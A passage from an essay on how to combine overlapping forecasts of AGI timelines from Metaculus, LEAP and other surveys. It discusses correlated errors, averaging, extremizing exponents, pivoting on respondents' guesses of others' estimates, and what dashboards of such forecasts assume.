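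The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts and LEAP's superforecasters both gave a median of 2047, but this match is poor evidence for that year. AI improved a great deal in the roughly two and a half years between the surveys, and 80,000 Hours thinks the researchers would probably have given earlier dates by 2025. If so, the medians match only because the surveys took place at different times. The medians also understate how much the researchers differ from LEAP's experts. The two groups' medians are only three years apart, but the researchers' date for a 25 percent chance is about seven years earlier than the experts'.

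80,000 Hours also points out that every group has brought its estimates forward in recent years. The researchers' median moved forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which 80,000 Hours attributes to the surprising success of ChatGPT and other language models. If the other groups reacted to the same events, their shared change of mind should count as roughly one confirmation of faster progress rather than several. The groups still disagree by decades, however, about what those events imply about AGI.

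### Agreement between sources that differ

Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence when they recruit different people, use different methods and tend to err in different directions. Different recruitment reduces the effect of a shared background, and different methods make it less likely that both sources share a flaw. Agreement can be stronger evidence still when one source usually gives dates that are too early and the other usually gives dates that are too late.

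Suppose one source is usually up to ten years too early, another is usually up to ten years too late, and both forecast 2040. The first forecast suggests a date between 2040 and 2050, and the second a date between 2030 and 2040, so together they suggest about 2040. If both sources were usually up to ten years too early, their agreement would leave the whole range from 2040 to 2050 open.

In this case, the sources' errors go in opposite directions. Barnett's students who never get the same problem wrong are an extreme example. He admits it is unrealistic, though people with complementary skills can come close. The effective-number formula also allows for this effect, since two equally accurate, unbiased sources with an error correlation of −0.5 are worth four independent ones.

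Goldman illustrates why an expected bias matters with a study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader could predict without opening a company's study that its conclusions would not be unfavourable, so such a result adds little evidence, while an unfavourable one would be harder to dismiss.

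Leaders of AI companies, who have commercial reasons to sound optimistic, have said that AGI will arrive within two to five years. Their agreement with Metaculus' early date therefore only weakly supports it, although they also know more than outsiders about the next generation of systems. If one of them predicted 2050, that forecast would deserve more attention because it would be less expected.

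In the earlier XPT, superforecasters expected less of AI than the experts did, so their slightly earlier AGI date in LEAP is somewhat surprising and makes the agreement there more valuable as corroboration. It would be more valuable still if they had answered through a different organisation, without the same notes and without having to predict the panel's vote.

The number of people on each side is a poor substitute for these differences. Goldman argues that a smaller group can deserve more weight if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another. Suppose 1,900 platform users and 60 panelists are equally accurate as individuals, but the users' errors have a correlation of 0.1 and the panelists' errors have a correlation of 0.02. By the effective-number formula, the platform is equivalent to about ten independent people and the panel to about 28.

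### What disagreement reveals

When two overlapping sources disagree, what they share wasn't enough to produce the same answer. Suppose that each source's date for a milestone has a typical error of six years. The typical gap between their dates is then 3.8 years if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and 8.5 years if their errors are uncorrelated. LEAP's experts and Metaculus are 17 years apart on AGI. A gap that large would be very surprising if both sources were unbiased and had highly correlated errors of about six years. Either their errors are much larger, they have different biases, or they are answering substantially different questions.

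The three-year gap between LEAP's experts and superforecasters is less informative. With the same typical error of six years, a gap of three years or less would occur 28 percent of the time if the groups were independent, and 57 percent of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.8. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that the groups are dependent.

A gap between two forecasts of the same event also means that at least one of them is wrong by at least half the gap. If 2033 and 2050 were forecasts of the same event, that would be eight and a half years. But the gap doesn't measure any error the two forecasts share, because subtracting one from the other cancels it. If AGI arrived in 2070, Metaculus would be 37 years too early and LEAP's experts 20 years too early, and any date between the two forecasts would also be too early.

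Sources can also differ in how their forecasts change over time. Metaculus's median date for AGI moved two years later in the year to February 2026. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. The periods and questions don't match exactly, but these changes are hard to explain if both sources simply repeat one common opinion.

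However, a source can disagree with another without adding any information. In one of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die, gives the opposite of Beth's answer if he rolls a six, and copies her otherwise. He disagrees with her one time in six, but we learn nothing about the problem from his answers that we couldn't learn from hers. Similarly, a panel that copied Metaculus and added some random variation would look more independent than it was. But the XPT groups failed to converge even after hearing each other's arguments, which suggests a real difference in judgement rather than noise.

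Forecasters' reasons are the best way to tell the difference, and overlap can make those reasons easier to find. LEAP gave every panelist the same estimate that self-driving taxis provided 0.27 percent of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland forecast 2.2 percent for 2027, while the median expert forecast 7.3 percent. Starting from 0.27 percent, a share that doubles every year reaches about 2.2 percent after three years, and one that triples reaches about 7.3 percent. Mayland expected the share to roughly double each year because he thought regulation and manufacturing would slow the taxis' spread from city to city. Because he and the experts started from the same figure, the gap between their forecasts reflects how fast they expected the share to grow.

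## Combining forecasts that share information

A reader or website that wants one figure from several overlapping sources has to choose a rule for combining them. If the sources mostly repeat the same evidence, the combined forecast should stay close to the individual forecasts. If each source has evidence the others lack, the combined forecast should often be more confident than any of them. The published forecasts don't show how much evidence the sources share, so every rule relies on an assumption about it.

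### What an average keeps and what it loses

Averaging protects against double counting. If three sources each forecast 80 percent, the average is 80 percent, and adding ten more copies of the same forecast doesn't change it. However, the average is also 80 percent when the three sources have separate evidence, which would justify more confidence.

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) gives the example of a patient who has a scan and a blood test. One doctor sees only the scan and puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90 percent. Another sees only the blood test and also says 90 percent. Someone who saw both results should be more confident than either doctor, but the average and the median of the two forecasts are both 90 percent.

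When two tests that err independently each give a patient a 90 percent chance of being healthy, the combined probability depends on how common the illness is. If half of such patients are healthy, it is 98.8 percent. If 95 percent are healthy, each test result lowers the probability, and the two together bring it down to 81 percent. Combining the forecasts therefore gives a probability above 90 percent only if the starting probability is below 90 percent.

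Satopää disputes the common explanation that averages are weak because they count shared information too many times, and analyses two experts who share one piece of evidence and each have another of their own. Suppose that both start from 2050 as the date of a milestone. A report they have both read moves the date six years earlier, the first expert's own evidence moves it three years earlier, and the second's moves it five years earlier. The experts forecast 2041 and 2039, which average 2040. Someone with all three pieces of evidence would add the shifts together and forecast 2036.

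The average includes the full six years from the report but only half of the eight years from the private evidence, so it gives the report the right weight and the private evidence too little. A reader who has only the two forecasts can't give the private evidence more weight without also giving the report more. If the three pieces of evidence are typically equally important, the best compromise is to take two-thirds of the experts' combined shift of 20 years, which gives a date of 2036.7. This counts the report one and a third times and each private piece two-thirds of a time, so a moderate amount of double counting improves the forecast.

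The best date lies outside the range of the two forecasts. Satopää shows more generally that if well-calibrated forecasters with finite information sometimes disagree, no rule that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts can use everything the forecasters know.

Averages do much better when forecasters share nearly all their information. In 1906, 787 people at a country fair in Plymouth guessed the weight of an ox, and their average was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Satopää points out that the guessers had all looked at the same ox. AI forecasters who have all read the same benchmark results are in a similar position, but those results may be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

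### Extremizing and its exponent

Extremizing tries to restore the confidence that averaging loses. The usual formula changes a combined probability p to

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

which raises the odds to the power a. If a is 1, nothing changes. A forecast of 80 percent, or 4 to 1, becomes 8 to 1 (88.9 percent) if a is 1.5, and 64 to 1 (98.5 percent) if a is 3.

In Kahn's model, the right way to combine forecasts from equally good sources that start from even odds is to multiply their average log-odds by the effective number of sources. For three sources, that number is 1 if they share all their information and 3 if they share none.

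Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* why averaged forecasts may need to be moved closer to 0 or 100 percent. One reason is that a forecast near either limit has more room to err toward 50 percent than away from it. Suppose the evidence supports 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, and two forecasters misjudge the odds by a factor of three in opposite directions. Their forecasts are 96.4 and 75 percent, which average 85.7 percent. Taking the median of a large group avoids this problem.

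The other reason affects medians too. Sensible forecasters who know they are missing information move their answers towards 50 percent. Each may be right to do so, but the group has some of the information that each member lacks. If everyone says 60 percent for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident.

Baron and colleagues tested this on 80 two-option questions from the first year of the geopolitical tournament in which many superforecasters earned their title. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 1, 2012. For each question, they split forecasters into two groups by self-rated expertise, then looked for the exponent that gave the lowest (best) Brier score.

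| Forecasts combined | Best exponent | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, more expert | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Median, more expert | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Mean, less expert | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Median, less expert | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The less expert group needed larger exponents, as expected if each member knew a smaller part of the evidence. After extremizing, its combined forecasts were better than those of the self-described experts. The improvements are probably somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose the exponents using the same questions they scored, but leaving out one question at a time barely changed the exponents.

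In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) compared ways of combining forecasts, using predictions of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Their method, which has a single adjustable parameter, outperformed several widely used ones.

### Why the exponent may not suit AI

An extremizing exponent of 2 or 3 suits a crowd whose members know different things. A question about Italian politics may attract people who follow different newspapers, parties and economic data. Forecasters of AI benchmarks are more likely to have read the same few charts, and LEAP gives all its panelists the same notes. Metaculus users can also see the community prediction, so their forecasts may already reflect what others know, in which case extremizing would count that information again.

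The time until an answer is known also matters. Questions in the tournament were open for an average of 56 days, whereas much of what will determine AI progress in 2040 hasn't happened yet. Baron and colleagues expect a question to need less extremizing when nobody can obtain the missing information, because forecasters don't moderate their forecasts to allow for evidence that doesn't exist. They have also found cases where the best exponent was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

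Another problem is that the formula always moves forecasts away from 50 percent. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes moving them away from a prior probability, the starting probability before considering the evidence, as the more precise approach. LEAP's median forecast that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 was about 20 percent. With an exponent of 1.78, the usual formula reduces it to about 8 percent. But mathematicians' record suggests a starting probability of roughly 4 percent, and moving away from that with the same exponent raises the forecast to about 50 percent.

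Extremizing can also magnify an error that everyone shares. The XPT's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. An exponent of 1.78 would have cut this to about 0.1 percent, but AI achieved it. One miss doesn't show that extremizing would hurt on average, but the superforecasters were also too low on three AI benchmarks, and the formula would have made all those forecasts worse.

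A general-purpose extremizing exponent for AI forecasts therefore seems hard to justify. Metaculus extremized its former record-weighted forecast, but that forecast scored almost the same as the community prediction on questions that resolved in 2021, so the benefit of extremizing may be small even where there is a long record.

### Asking people to guess the average

The right correction depends on how much information is private, so it would help to ask forecasters a question that reveals this. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll ask each person for an estimate and a guess at everyone else's average estimate. Palley introduced this method, called pivoting, in a 2016 doctoral dissertation, *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*.

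A forecaster knows that the others have the shared information but can't see their private evidence. Her guess about them therefore relies more heavily on what is shared than her own estimate does. If a group's average estimate is earlier than its average guess, the private evidence probably points to an earlier date. The simplest version of the rule, the minimal pivot, moves the average further in that direction by the size of the gap:

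Minimal pivot = 2 × average estimate − average guess

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes a correction twice as large:

Neutral pivot = 3 × average estimate − 2 × average guess

Suppose a large panel is estimating when AGI will arrive. The shared evidence points to 2050, while the members' private evidence points to 2040 on average, and pooling everything would give 2040. Members who have private evidence give it half of the weight in their estimates. The table shows what the members would answer under Rilling's model if all of them had private evidence, and if only half did.

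| | Everyone has private evidence | Half have private evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 2045.0 | 2047.5 |
| Average guess at others' estimates | 2047.5 | 2049.4 |
| Minimal pivot | 2042.5 | 2045.6 |
| Neutral pivot | 2040.0 | 2043.8 |

Both rules improve on the average without going past 2040. The neutral pivot is exactly right in the first case because the right correction under the model is twice the gap. In the second case the right correction is four times the gap, but a reader who has only the answers doesn't know that.

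Rilling proves that for large crowds of this kind, doubling the gap is the largest fixed correction that never does worse than the average in expected squared error. He also calculates that the neutral pivot has about a 94 percent chance of beating the minimal one. He gets that figure by assuming, for convenience rather than from data on real crowds, that every proportion of informed people and every weight they give their private evidence is equally likely.

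### How well pivoting has worked

Palley and Soll tested the method on biased coins, where they could control what each participant saw. Everyone saw the same set of tosses, some or all participants saw additional tosses, and they estimated the coin's chance of landing heads. In another of their experiments, people estimated the total price of groceries from photographs. Rilling applied both versions of the rule to these data. The table gives each method's typical error, measured as root mean squared error.

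| Task | Average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: everyone has a private sample | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins: some people have private samples | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Coins: some people share one extra sample | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Grocery prices | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |

The minimal pivot cut the error by 29 percent when everyone had a private sample, but by only 8 percent when the informed participants had all seen the same extra tosses, a difference that could be due to chance. Rilling's guarantee doesn't cover that last case, which may be the closest to AI forecasting because people with inside knowledge often work at the same few companies and may know the same things.

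The neutral pivot did better than the average in all 12 experiments that Rilling examined, but in most of them participants estimated existing facts, such as the calories in a meal. Two involved forecasts of college basketball games, where the pivot reduced the error by only 3 percent in one round of the tournament and less than 1 percent in another.

Pivoting and extremizing also seem to help at different probabilities. In the coin experiments, participants' answers leaned towards 50 percent, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair. Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most when the true chance of heads was near 50 percent, whereas extremizing should help most when it is near 0 or 100 percent.

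Applying the rule to AGI raises further difficulties. The rule uses averages, and an average date is meaningless if some panelists think AGI may never arrive. A panel would do better to ask for the probability of AGI by a fixed year. The rule also relies on panelists having a reasonable sense of what their colleagues think. If panelists average 2045 but wrongly believe that their colleagues expect 2055, the minimal pivot gives 2035, and the ten-year correction reflects only their mistake. If they can look up the current average, they will report it as their guess of what their colleagues expect, and the correction disappears.

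Pivoting requires each panelist's own probability and their guess at the average probability the other panelists are giving at the time. LEAP has come close to collecting these data. Its first wave asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each scenario of AI progress in 2030. That question resembles the required guess, but it concerns a vote several years later, and panelists didn't also state how likely they thought each scenario was.

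### Learning the right weights from past forecasts

A dashboard with a long enough record could learn how to combine its sources without asking anyone new questions. Lin and Chen (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, studied how long that record must be. In their model, each expert sees one of m possible signals, and the experts' signals may depend on one another in any way. The number of resolved questions needed to come within a set distance of the best possible combination rule grows at least as fast as m^(n − 2), where n is the number of experts.

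If each expert has ten possible signals, every additional expert multiplies this lower limit on the number of questions by ten, so going from three experts to six multiplies it by a thousand. If the experts are conditionally independent, a fixed number of questions is enough, however many experts there are. The difficulty comes from learning how the experts' signals depend on one another.

A dashboard can reduce the difficulty by estimating only one correlation for each pair of sources. But six sources have 15 pairs, and even one correlation is hard to estimate precisely from the few AI questions that several sources have answered in the same form.

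Small errors in such estimates can make a combined forecast less accurate than either source alone. Suppose two sources each have a typical error of six years, with a correlation of 0.8. Equal weights are best, and they give an average with a typical error of 5.7 years. If a short record makes the sources' errors look like five and seven years, the standard formula for the best weights gives the first source a weight of 117 percent and the second minus 17 percent. The resulting forecast has a true typical error of 6.2 years.

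This helps explain the "forecast combination puzzle". Lin and Chen note that simple averages have often beaten more sophisticated methods, and that many studies had only 24 to 100 past events to learn from. Their own result also assumes that future questions resemble past ones. Questions about AGI may not resemble the questions about next year's benchmarks on which forecasters have a record.

### How badly a fixed rule can do

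Without a record, one has to combine forecasts by the same rule, whatever the sources know. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) measures how much worse such a rule can do than someone who has all the evidence, using the squared difference between their forecasts. Always forecasting 50 percent gives a squared difference of at most 0.25.

In the worst case, two experts each see a signal that is useless alone but decisive together with the other. For example, each expert might see the flip of a different fair coin, and the event happens if the coins land differently. Both experts always forecast 50 percent, although anyone who saw both coins would know the outcome. No rule that uses only their forecasts can improve on a 50 percent forecast.

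Two forecasts are easier to combine well if one expert knows everything the other knows and more, even if the reader can't tell which expert that is. Suppose the less informed expert says 50 percent and the other, who knows the outcome, says 100 percent. The average is 75 percent, and its squared distance from the right answer is 0.0625, which is the most that averaging can lose when one expert knows more in this way. Always choosing the more extreme forecast has a higher worst-case loss, at least 0.0714. The best possible rule loses at most about 0.0225.

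Arieli and colleagues show that even with many conditionally independent experts, no fixed rule for combining forecasts can guarantee much better results than always saying 50 percent, because the experts' starting probability is unknown. If ten such experts all started at 20 percent and now say 30, each forecast is evidence for the event, and together they raise its probability to 98 percent. If they all started at 40 percent, the same ten forecasts lower it to less than 1 percent.

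These are worst cases, and AI forecasting sources are unlikely to match them. Still, no formula for combining published forecasts can supply the starting probability of AGI by a given year. Reading the forecasters' reasons can help, because it shows what they started from and what changed their minds.

### What a dashboard's average assumes

Suppose an AGI dashboard averages three medians from 2026: October 2032 from Metaculus, 2050 from LEAP's experts and 2047 from LEAP's superforecasters. The result is 2043, with two-thirds of the weight on LEAP because FRI reports LEAP's two groups separately. Averaging the LEAP groups first and then combining the result with Metaculus gives about 2041. Adding another row from the same panel could therefore shift the dashboard's headline date by years without any new evidence about AI.

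Equal weights are best if the rows are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. The rows must also describe the same event, but the Metaculus and LEAP questions describe different ones. LEAP's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Using the experts' unconditional median of about 2057 would by itself make the three-row average more than two years later.

A better dashboard would average the probabilities of AGI by a fixed year. Metaculus gave about a 50 percent chance of AGI by late 2032, and LEAP's experts gave less than 20 percent, so the average is between 25 and 35 percent. This method also accounts for the possibility that AGI never arrives. The two sources still define AGI differently, so the dashboard should also show their separate forecasts. A reader who sees only an average date of about 2041 wouldn't know that neither source's forecast is close to that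 year.

### Collecting data that keeps the information separate

Platforms and panels could make their forecasts much easier to combine by recording each person's answer before showing them anyone else's. The experiments on Estimize suggest that blind answers produce a more accurate average, even though individuals forecast better after seeing other people's answers. A panel can get both benefits by asking for a blind forecast first, then showing the crowd's figure and allowing a revision. If it keeps both answers, readers can use the first to look for independent support and the second to see each person's final view. The blind stage is also the right time to ask each person to guess what others will forecast, which pivoting requires.

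Surveys could also ask participants where else they have forecast the same event and which published forecasts they remember seeing. One such question would have shown how many of the 38 superforecasters in FRI's economics survey also belonged to LEAP. Baron and colleagues suggest asking people to estimate what share of the information available to others they also have. People may find this hard to judge, but even rough answers would help in choosing an exponent.

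Publishing individual forecasts would let outsiders test methods that the organisers hadn't thought of. Rilling could evaluate the neutral pivot on 12 experiments because earlier researchers had released their participants' answers. Similarly, Samotsvety's separate figure for members who had been less involved in effective altruism showed a difference within the group that wasn't visible in its headline forecast.

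The main objection is privacy, since employees of AI companies may refuse to take part if colleagues could identify their answers. Organisers could replace names with codes and group employers into broad categories. If two organisations gave a person the same code, with that person's consent, researchers could count shared members directly. Once enough questions had resolved, they could also check whether those members made the same errors in both places.
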